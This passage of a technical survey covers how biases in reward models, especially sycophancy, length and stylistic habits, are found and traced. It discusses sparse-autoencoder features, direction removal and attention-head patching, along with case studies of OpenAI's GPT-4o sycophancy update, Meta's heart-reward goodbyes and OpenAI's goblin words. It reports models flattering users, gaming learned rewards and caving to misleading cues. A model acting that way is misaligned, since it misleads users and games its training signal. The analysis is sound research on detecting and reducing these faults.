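In 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six layers of a preference model (another name for a reward model). The model was built on GPT-J, an open language model with roughly 7 billion parameters, and trained on the HH-RLHF dataset. Because the features came from earlier layers, the researchers couldn't just multiply activations by weights to find each feature's effect on the reward. They used gradients to estimate it, then removed the top 300 features one at a time and recalculated the reward.

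Many of the features were superficial. One responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the score of one chosen response from 4.79 to 6.02. Several others penalised web addresses. The reward model scored a correct answer about the capital of France higher when "Thank you. No problem!" followed it. It also gave higher scores to responses that told the user they were right and admitted a mistake. Removing three features linked to such admissions reversed only part of that increase.

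A reader who counted phrases in HH-RLHF concluded that the labels could explain the penalty on web addresses, although in many individual pairs the preferred response was the one with the address. The study covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward differences, and many of its test responses were unlike anything an assistant would write. It also didn't check whether simply reading high-scoring responses would have revealed the same patterns.

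### Building the features into the score

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided the error term by making the features part of the reward model. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 models, using only the last token of each sentence, where they expected to find information about the whole sentence. They then discarded all later layers and attached a weight to each feature:

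r = Σ f_i·w_i

Training on about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs changed the weights and the remaining layers, but not the part of the autoencoder that computes the features. The resulting model, SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model), produces scores that split exactly into contributions from each feature. However, the layers that feed the autoencoder changed during training, so the features may be less distinct than the ones it originally found.

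GPT-4o labelled the features from texts that activated them. A feature labelled as harmful advice had a negative weight, and one labelled as ethical considerations had a positive weight. However, one of the published examples for the ethics feature is a polite closing line inviting further questions. The feature's positive weight may therefore reward polite endings, which its label doesn't mention, as well as ethical considerations.

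Zhang and colleagues next picked the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores rose for the correct responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for other responses. Changing a weight can affect only responses that activate the feature, so the test shows only that the feature was active mainly on correct responses to safety prompts. The higher scores also don't necessarily mean that the reward model ranked those responses first more often.

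The design didn't seem to make the reward model less accurate. The version built from half of an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a full-size conventional model from Skywork. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the autoencoder's, so the features learned from ordinary text helped.

### From features back to preference pairs

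Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to find the training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. They trained reward models from Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each model's activations. For each feature, they added up its activation over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

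s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for relevance to safety, and 32 received the top rating. A preference pair ranks highly if its chosen response activates the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than its rejected response does.

Shi and colleagues tested the ranking by swapping the labels of the top pairs and training new reward models. The table shows the 1B model's accuracy on RewardBench.

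| How they chose the pairs to swap | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By difference in reward | 89.9 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Swapping about 500 of the 102,000 labels lowered safety accuracy by 9 points. Choosing which pairs to swap by features didn't hurt chat accuracy, but choosing them by their difference in reward hurt it badly. The 3B model gave similar results.

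This is causal evidence that a small set of pairs has a large effect on how the reward model treats safety, but it doesn't show that an autoencoder is needed to find them. Many of the top pairs probably contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, so a language-model judge, or even a search for common refusal phrases, might find them too. The study didn't compare its ranking with either method.

Removing the lowest-ranked pairs, which might be mislabelled, helped less. With 4 percent removed, safety accuracy rose from 92.3 to 94.2 in the 1B model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in the 3B model. Accuracy in the 1B model varied by almost 2 points depending on how many random pairs the researchers removed, so some of that model's gain may be noise.

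The feature with the highest score is a reason to be cautious about the labels. GPT-4o labeled it as content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes, but its score of 0.59 means it was more active in the chosen responses, which are usually the safer ones. It may respond to any discussion of such themes, including responses that condemn them.

### Removing a direction

A team that already suspects a particular bias doesn't need a dictionary of features. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built one direction for each suspected bias, using the same difference of averages as steering but on the final activation. If p is this direction, scaled to length 1, they removed it from each activation:

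h_new = h − α·(p·h)·p

With α = 1, this removes the direction completely. Putting the new activation into the reward formula gives

r_new = r − α·(p·h)·(w·p)

The direction behaves like a feature with activation p·h and weight w·p. The fix subtracts that feature's contribution from the score and needs no retraining.

They tested five reward models. Three came from Skywork's second generation, one from Ai2, and one was an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa, a small language model. These results are for the Ai2 model, which started from Llama 3.1 8B:

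| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a long correct answer to an incorrect one | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the correct answer sounds unsure | 22.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Variation in accuracy with the position of the correct option | 10.8 points | 7.9 points |
| Accepts a user's wrong suggestion | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| Accepts a user's correct suggestion | 82.6% | 37.2% |

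**Length.** The first test used school mathematics problems. The Ai2 model preferred a short correct answer to an incorrect one 81 percent of the time, and expanding the correct answer lowered that rate by 25 percentage points. The Skywork models also penalised long answers, probably because their developers had tried to remove the opposite bias. The DeBERTa model still favoured long answers. It did no better than guessing when the correct answer was short, but chose the correct answer 84 percent of the time when it was long. Removing the direction closed most of the gap between short and long answers in four models and made little difference in the fifth.

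**Overconfidence.** All five models scored direct answers higher than ones that began by admitting doubt, even when the answer was wrong. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Skywork's Llama model originally favoured the direct version of a correct answer about 99 percent of the time, whether or not it could answer the question itself. After this bias was removed, it favoured the direct version 65 percent of the time on questions it could answer and 34 percent on those it couldn't. The reward model evidently had some information about its own reliability, but the preference for confidence had outweighed it.

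The fix can also remove useful information. When responses ended with a stated confidence level, completely removing the direction raised the correlation between the level that one Skywork model preferred and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered the correlation in another from 0.35 to 0.13. Removing half of the direction avoided that loss.

**Answer order.** Fein and colleagues also say a linear fix can reduce answer-order bias, but the evidence is weaker. The fix helped the DeBERTa model a lot, cutting the variation on mathematics questions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The newer models improved slightly or not at all.

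**Sycophancy.** The researchers tested whether the reward model favoured agreeing with an answer suggested in the user's message. On questions the models could otherwise answer correctly, they accepted a wrong suggestion 24 to 63 percent of the time. Removing the direction for agreement often reduced this, but it also made the models reject correct suggestions that would have helped them (last row of the table).

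One reason is that agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong. A single direction for agreement contributes in the same way whether the user is right or wrong, so removing it can't penalise only agreement with errors. A direction specific to agreeing with errors would work better, if one existed. The researchers trained linear classifiers to tell agreement with wrong suggestions from agreement with right ones, but these scored AUCs of only 0.49 to 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for linear classifiers detecting length.

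**Model style.** Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under a given language model than under nine others. Rewards had an average correlation of only about 0.1 with this measure, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. This fits the finding that reward models can learn which model wrote a response. However, the test doesn't control for quality, so Qwen-like responses may simply have been better. Removing one direction didn't reliably stop classifiers from detecting style.

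Removing the directions for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. Removing the length direction brought a small practical gain when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and nearly all of the increase came from the DeBERTa model.

Skywork and Ai2 both trained a reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, but Skywork's accepted wrong suggestions 31 percent of the time and Ai2's 58 percent. Since the base model is the same, this difference in sycophancy must come from the preference data or the training method.

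### Objectives with names

Researchers can also design a reward model so that each part scores a named quality. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this with ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They took a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and trained 19 outputs, or heads, to predict ratings from eight datasets. The heads score qualities such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and code readability. A small network weights each head's score according to the prompt, so safety can count for more when a request is dangerous. The weights are never negative and add up to one.

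Most of the ratings rose with verbosity. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every objective:

reward = Σ weight_i(prompt) · (score_i − λ_i·verbosity)

They chose each λ_i so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. But even when the correlation over a whole dataset is zero, a length bias can remain among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones compared in policy training. Fein and colleagues found this problem with another correction, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts but left the correlation within prompts at about 0.1.

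ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for a conventional reward model based on Llama 3 8B. RewardBench tests the combined reward, so the score doesn't show whether each head measures what its name suggests.

A 2026 audit tried to test the heads separately. Some of its labels appear to be wrong, because it reports results for heads called engagement, relevance and harmlessness, which are not among the 19 objectives that Wang and colleagues list. The table covers only the five heads named after ratings in HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset. It shows how often each head gave the higher score to the preferred response in 800 HH-RLHF pairs, and to the higher-rated response in HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in the property the head is named after.

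| Head | HH-RLHF | Pairs that differ mainly in this property |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

If people preferred the shorter response in most of these pairs, even a perfect measure of verbosity would score below 50 percent in the first column, so that column doesn't show that the heads are wrong. The second column is a fairer test, and the verbosity head does very well on it. The complexity result is less certain because it comes from only 35 pairs. The heads might also do worse on ratings from other sources, because HelpSteer2 is the successor to the dataset they were trained on.

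The helpfulness head is harder to interpret. Its scores correlated at 0.94 with those of the correctness head, so the two measure almost the same thing. If a high ArmoRM reward came mostly from the helpfulness head, an investigator couldn't safely conclude that correctness had mattered less.

### Weights on a written rubric

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from a much longer list. They started with the constitution that Anthropic published to describe how its Claude models should behave, and had Claude Opus 4.7 turn it into 329 items that a language model can score. Their experiments used 89 of these. Unlike the rubrics that ARGO distils from an existing reward model, this one defines a new reward:

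reward = Σ weight_j · score_j

Some items, such as sycophancy, can't be scored from the response alone. The grader compares the response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance differs. This separates sycophancy from sincere agreement, which the single direction for agreement couldn't do.

Gaebler and colleagues repeated the procedure with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote responses, scored them on the rubric and ranked them using the constitution. The researchers then fitted the weights that best predicted each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma and close to zero for Qwen. It was negative only for GPT-OSS.

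All three used the same constitution and rubric, so the difference must come from the models. They could have differed in how they ranked the responses, how they scored sycophancy, or what they wrote. A fitted weight also depends on the other 88 items, and Gemma may have preferred some quality that the rubric missed and that was more common in sycophantic responses. Having one model rank and score another's responses would help separate these explanations. In an ordinary reward model, nobody would have seen the unwanted incentive.

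The researchers then made the weight on sycophancy more negative, picked the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those responses. They asked each model to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the difference also shrank when they rated arguments. The penalty worked even for GPT-OSS, whose fitted weight was already negative, so this result again doesn't show where the sycophancy came from.

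A readable reward can also block a bias that its items cannot represent. Gaebler and colleagues added gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations by switching some choices to the stereotyped occupation. Policies trained with conventional reward models became more biased as the researchers switched more labels, while those trained with the rubric hardly changed. The rubric has an item for treating people differently by gender, but none that records which gender benefits, so the fitted weights could not directly favour the stereotype.

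This protects the policy but makes the reward less useful for tracing bias. The labels could be heavily biased without any weight in the rubric showing it, so a team checking its raters for bias still has to examine the preference data.

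## How optimisation turns a biased reward into biased behaviour

When a reward model favours agreement, how much more often the trained policy agrees also depends on how strongly training optimises for reward and on what the reference policy already tends to do. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship for an idealised version of RLHF, and it helps to explain real cases that OpenAI and Meta have described.

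### Reweighting the reference policy

The exact solution to the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a weight, e^(βr), and divides the result by a constant Z, the average of these weights over the reference policy's responses.

Let g be 1 for a response that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it, so that the average of g is the share of responses that agree. If E means an average over the reference policy's responses, training changes this share by

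E[g·e^(βr)]/Z − E[g]

Since Z = E[e^(βr)], this equals

(E[g·e^(βr)] − E[g]·E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Z is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing responses have more weight on average than correcting ones. The same formula applies to any behaviour that researchers can score, such as length.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the result is easier to use in terms of odds. If m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ that of the correcting ones,

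odds of agreement after training = odds before training · m₁/m₀

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change in the share of agreeing responses is approximately

β · p(1 − p) · reward gap

where p is the share that agreed before training. For weak optimisation, the test is therefore whether agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

### A reward gap of half a point

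Suppose raters prefer agreement to correction in 62 percent of comparisons about the Great Wall. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. For simplicity, suppose all agreeing responses have the same reward and all correcting responses score half a point less.

Under the reference policy, 30 percent of responses agree, so the odds of agreement are 0.43. Training multiplies these odds by e^(0.5β), which is 2.72 at β = 2. The odds rise to 1.16, and the share of agreeing responses rises to 54 percent.

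| β | Agreement, exact solution | Agreement, weak-optimisation estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 54% | 51% |
| 10 | 98% | 135% |

The estimate is good at first but eventually gives an impossible answer. In the exact solution, a feature that raters preferred in 62 percent of comparisons appears in 98 percent of responses. A β of 10 corresponds to 0.1 in the inverse convention, which is a common setting for DPO. Real training may stop well short of the exact solution, however.

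Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears when the reference policy is confident, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger. If the reference policy agreed in 1 percent of its responses, the same reward gap would raise agreement to 2.7 percent at β = 2 and to 60 percent at β = 10.

### From the labels to the reward gap

Only mixed pairs, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, can tell a reward model how to rank agreement against correction. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair, then under ideal conditions

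reward gap = average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over mixed pairs

The conditions are unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any response any score, and choices that the Bradley-Terry model can describe exactly.

The bias in this formula is toward whatever the user believes. Raters could favour responses that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes a policy, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach a reward model to favour agreement.

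Raters might do this out of kindness or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, an arrangement that Lambert questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. A fairly simple test would be to have the prompt writers and a separate group label the same mixed pairs, then compare the two groups' average log-odds.

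Real choices may not fit any set of scores. For example, raters may prefer A to B and B to C, but also C to A. In one constructed case with four responses, the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.07. The sign is safe only if the reward model fits the choices well enough:

reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the probabilities for mixed pairs, all of which lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22, so average log-odds of 0.5 guarantee a gap of at least 0.28. With an average error of 5 points, the same log-odds don't guarantee any gap.

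The formula is also less useful for working backwards from a reward gap to its source. Shapira and colleagues treat a gap as a sign of what raters prefer, which is right under their assumptions. But in a real reward model, a gap can also come from the base model, as Christian and colleagues found, or from the fitting, as in *Aligning to Illusions*.

They also think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or supervision by other models. That may not reduce models' tendency to agree with users, since the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering responses much more often than people did.

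### When most raters prefer agreement but the reward does not

It might seem that the reward gap must be positive if raters prefer the agreeing response in most mixed pairs. But log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose four in five of the agreeing responses are polite and beat corrections 70 percent of the time, while the fifth is so gushing that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Overall, agreement wins 56 percent of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are

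0.8 · 0.85 + 0.2 · (−4.60) = −0.24

The reward therefore favours correction on average, and very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. An investigator who only counted wins would have predicted an increase in agreement.

Stronger optimisation, at β = 1, changes the result again. The gushing responses have almost disappeared, and the polite ones have more than twice the weight of corrections. If the reference policy agreed 30 percent of the time, the tuned policy agrees 44 percent of the time. The reward gap predicted the wrong result at this β because it was an average over responses that the tuned policy no longer gives.

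Rare responses with very high rewards can have an even larger effect. Suppose all the agreeing responses score 1 and almost all the corrections score 0, but one correction in a hundred is excellent and scores 3. The reward gap favours agreement by 0.97 points. Starting again from 30 percent, the exact solution gives

| β | Responses that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 9% |

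As β grows, the weight of the excellent corrections rises so quickly that they eventually dominate. If the groups were reversed, a few flattering responses with extreme scores could lead strong optimisation to produce flattery, even if the reward favoured correction on average. Investigators should therefore compare m₁ with m₀ at the β they intend to use, as well as the average rewards. However, m₁ and m₀ are difficult to estimate because a small sample may miss the responses that contribute most to them.

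### Choosing the best of several responses

Best-of-n sampling also reweights the reference policy. If U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, keeping the best of n samples multiplies that response's probability by

n·U^(n − 1)

With n = 10, a response at the 90th percentile becomes almost four times as likely, while one at the median becomes about one-fiftieth as likely. The share of responses that agree changes by n·Cov(g, U^(n − 1)). This result is exact for real models, apart from ties, because the method involves no training that could stop early.

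Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the responses, so it makes no difference how far one response outscores another. In the last example, the highest-scoring of four samples would agree 74 percent of the time, and bringing agreement back to 30 percent would take about 170 samples. Raising the excellent corrections' score from 3 to 300 would change neither figure.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user rejects the model's answer and asks whether it is sure.

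For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 responses from a model instructed to support the user's view and 64 from the same model instructed to correct mistakes. They scored all 128 with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, with similar results across the three reward models. This happened slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user made a suggestion.

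These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but there were enough exceptions to matter. Some exceptions may reflect style, since a model told to support the user may also write more warmly or hedge less, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Editing a single response to agree or disagree, while keeping its style, would be a cleaner test.

Some of the prompts also contain no false belief. The paper lists a template in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one published example is a question about the model's favourite colour. If such prompts count toward the 30 to 40 percent, part of that figure is harmless agreement.

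The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-n sampling to an SFT version of Llama 3 8B, without telling it to agree with users or correct them. As predicted, when n grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap.

Some relationship was almost guaranteed because the same reward model measured the gap and chose the responses. But the gap was measured on responses that a different model had been instructed to write, and it could easily have failed to carry over to ordinary responses. The test therefore supports measuring the gap on instructed responses, which is convenient when a policy rarely gives one of the two kinds of response.

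The evidence from actual training is weaker. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the SFT model was more sycophantic than before. The study doesn't report the gap in the reward used for this training, so the comparison can't show that a reward gap caused the increase.

The theory also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum for each prompt separately, which real training only approximates. Since the theory treats the policy as a list of probabilities, it can't identify which parts of a network produce agreement, such as attention heads (components that move information between tokens).

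### A penalty that cancels the increase

In the worked example, subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing response makes the two kinds of response score the same, so agreement stays at 30 percent whatever the value of β. More generally, the penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with a false belief is

λ = (1/β)·ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, the one trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary tuned policy. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so it shifts probability between agreement and correction without changing the proportions within either group. A clear correction still gains on a confusing one.

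The penalty leaves the original 30 percent in place because it is meant only to prevent an increase. The penalty also depends on β when rewards vary within a group. In the example with rare, excellent corrections, it is 0.83 at β = 1, 0.19 at β = 2 and zero at β = 3.

Calculating a penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This would keep average agreement from rising, though agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. The method also needs a detector for both the false belief and the agreement. During training, the policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the facts that suit the user.

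The researchers didn't train a policy with their penalty. The nearest precedent is *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), which used a probe to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and penalised them. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. The result is good evidence that such penalties can work, but no one has tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training.

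### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the flattering GPT-4o update on April 24, 2025. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

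Training could increase agreement even if the primary reward still favoured correction. When training uses a weighted sum of rewards, the total reward gap is the weighted sum of the individual gaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward has a gap of −0.4, favouring correction, and the thumbs reward has a gap of +0.6, favouring agreement. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total gap is −0.1, and weak optimisation reduces agreement. With weights of 0.5 each, the total gap is +0.1, and weak optimisation increases agreement. Only the weights differ, so examining each reward separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

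This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI calls it an "early assessment" and gives no measured reward gaps. The company appears to have inferred the cause from what had changed and from what it knew about user feedback. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

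The company's tests before release didn't include a specific measure of sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluation results were generally good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Such trials rely partly on thumbs ratings, so if users reward flattery, the results can have the same bias as the reward and make the update look like an improvement.

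For GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, much like the penalty described above. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for its successor, gpt-5-main. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paid users. The new model differed in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reward.

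### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

Meta's experiment with user feedback provides better causal evidence because the researchers varied the strength of one reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses from the Meta AI chatbot users would mark with a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one. The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B assistant, weighting the heart reward at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety the same.

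| Weight on the heart reward | Change in hearts from users | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. The reward model could therefore use goodbyes to predict hearts without learning that users gave them because the conversation had gone well. With the largest weight on the heart reward, the assistant sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained with the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

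As the covariance result predicts, a property that went with high reward became more common, and more so when the reward had more weight. By contrast, the average length of responses changed by no more than 2 percent. Han and colleagues had made sure that the heart reward was only weakly correlated with length.

Since the three versions differed only in the weight, the heart reward must have caused the increase in goodbyes. The researchers didn't remove the goodbyes from the training data and repeat the experiment, so the link to those particular messages is less certain, though it is hard to think of a better explanation.

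Other rewards don't necessarily prevent this kind of problem. The helpfulness score fell by 4 percent with the smaller weight and 16 percent with the larger one. The heart reward model also penalised some appropriate refusals, because users rarely give refusals hearts. Filtering such examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to offset the bias.

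### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that arose by accident, unlike the one Bhalla and colleagues planted. After GPT-5.1 launched, "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52 percent more often. Both became even more common with GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as frequent per response with this personality as without it. That alone didn't show that training was the cause, because the personality's instructions asked for playful language.

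The company then compared responses from the model's reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other responses to the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the responses with these words in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined. This is essentially a test of the reward gap, applied to the policy's own responses. Comparing responses to the same task rules out the explanation that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores, but the responses with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways.

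The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The covariance result can't explain this, because it treats each prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a habit rewarded in one setting can spread to others. An investigator who measures the reward gap only on prompts where a habit appears could therefore miss the reward that caused it.

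OpenAI also found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's SFT data. It describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning makes the words more common, developers reuse the model's responses for SFT, and the next model starts with a stronger habit of using them. The same bias could therefore enter one model through its reward and a later model through its SFT data.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training before the company found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to Codex, its coding tool.

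This is a more convincing trace than the one for GPT-4o, because OpenAI measured the bias in the reward and followed the habit during training. The remaining step would be to repeat the training without the Nerdy reward and count mentions of goblins. OpenAI's account doesn't report that experiment. Mentions did fall after the personality was retired, but that can't replace the experiment, because removing the playful instructions would have reduced them anyway.

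## Finding the components that carry a bias in the trained model

A reward gap can help predict that a policy will agree with users more often, but it can't show what changed inside the network. Researchers can investigate this by swapping components between the checkpoints from before and after a training stage. If swapping a component also transfers the behaviour, the difference in behaviour between the two checkpoints depends on that component.

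Finding the components that carry a bias also helps trace its source. If the base model already contains the mechanism behind a bias, the preference pairs can't have created it, although they may have changed how often the model uses it.

### An early attempt with probes

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to work out from the trained model alone what preference training had taught it. They used PPO to train three small models, with 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue film reviews in positive language. The reward came from a published list of words that people had rated from very negative to very positive. They then fitted probes to sparse autoencoder features from the five layers that had changed most, and compared the probes' predictions with the ratings. The rank correlation was at most 0.09 and was statistically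 significant in only one of the three models. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76 to 92 percent correctly.

Probes on models trained with DPO looked far more successful, separating desirable from undesirable text at least 99.8 percent of the time, but they may only have been recognising toxic text. Marks and colleagues trained some of these models to be harmless and others to be toxic, reversed the labels for the toxic ones, and got nearly the same accuracy for both. A probe that recognised toxic text would do well on both kinds of model, and might do just as well on a model without preference training. To find what training added, researchers need to compare the trained model with an earlier checkpoint.

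### Eight heads behind four kinds of cue

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, made this comparison for models that give up a correct answer. They used multiple-choice questions and added a cue, meaning text that points to a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. There were four kinds:

- the user suggests an answer, as in "I think the answer is B"
- the prompt claims that the model has already chosen the wrong option
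- the prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example shows the same question with the wrong answer

A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue and switches to the suggested option with it.

The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible for the bias. At each token, a head computes a query and compares it with a key computed at every token so far. It gives each of those tokens a weight based on how well the key matches the query, and the weights add up to one. The head then collects information from each token, called its value, in proportion to the token's weight.

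For each answer that the cue had switched, the researchers patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output at the last token of the prompt with its output from the prompt without the cue. They ranked the heads by how many correct answers each patch restored, then patched the top eight together on other questions. This restored 92 percent of the switched answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 85 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and 69 percent in Gemma 2 9B. Patching eight random heads restored at most 8 percent. The Llama figure may be slightly high because the researchers had also used a fifth of its test cases to select the heads. In Qwen2.5 14B, the top eight heads restored only 44 percent, so the mechanism is more spread out in that model.

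Gupta and colleagues checked whether the eight heads were a mixture of separate mechanisms, with two heads for each kind of cue. They chose the heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth. The heads restored 60 to 98 percent of the answers across two models, so the cues share much of the mechanism.

The heads might also just copy an option's letter from the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested a similar possibility by having the user describe an answer instead of giving its label. Eight of the ten heads with the largest effect were the same in both versions, which is hard to explain by copying.

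### Whether training built the heads

If post-training had built this mechanism into the heads, restoring the base model's weights should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which started from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. In six of the heads, they replaced the query weights and output weights (which turn what a head collects into a change in the activations) with the base model's. On a fixed set of questions, the model chose the cued answer 80 percent of the time before the replacement and 81 to 82 percent after it.

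A failed swap tells us little unless we know that swaps can work, so the researchers also copied weights in the other direction. When they gave the base model the SFT model's first 12 layers, its rate of cued answers rose from 21 to 90 percent. The difference between the two models therefore lies at least partly in those early layers, which supply information to the six heads, and not in the heads' own query and output weights.

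The heads also contribute to caving in the base model. When the researchers put eight ordinary turns of dialogue before each question, the Llama base model began to cave without further training. Patching six heads reversed 53 percent of the resulting switches, compared with 2 percent on average for random heads.

### How the chat format misleads

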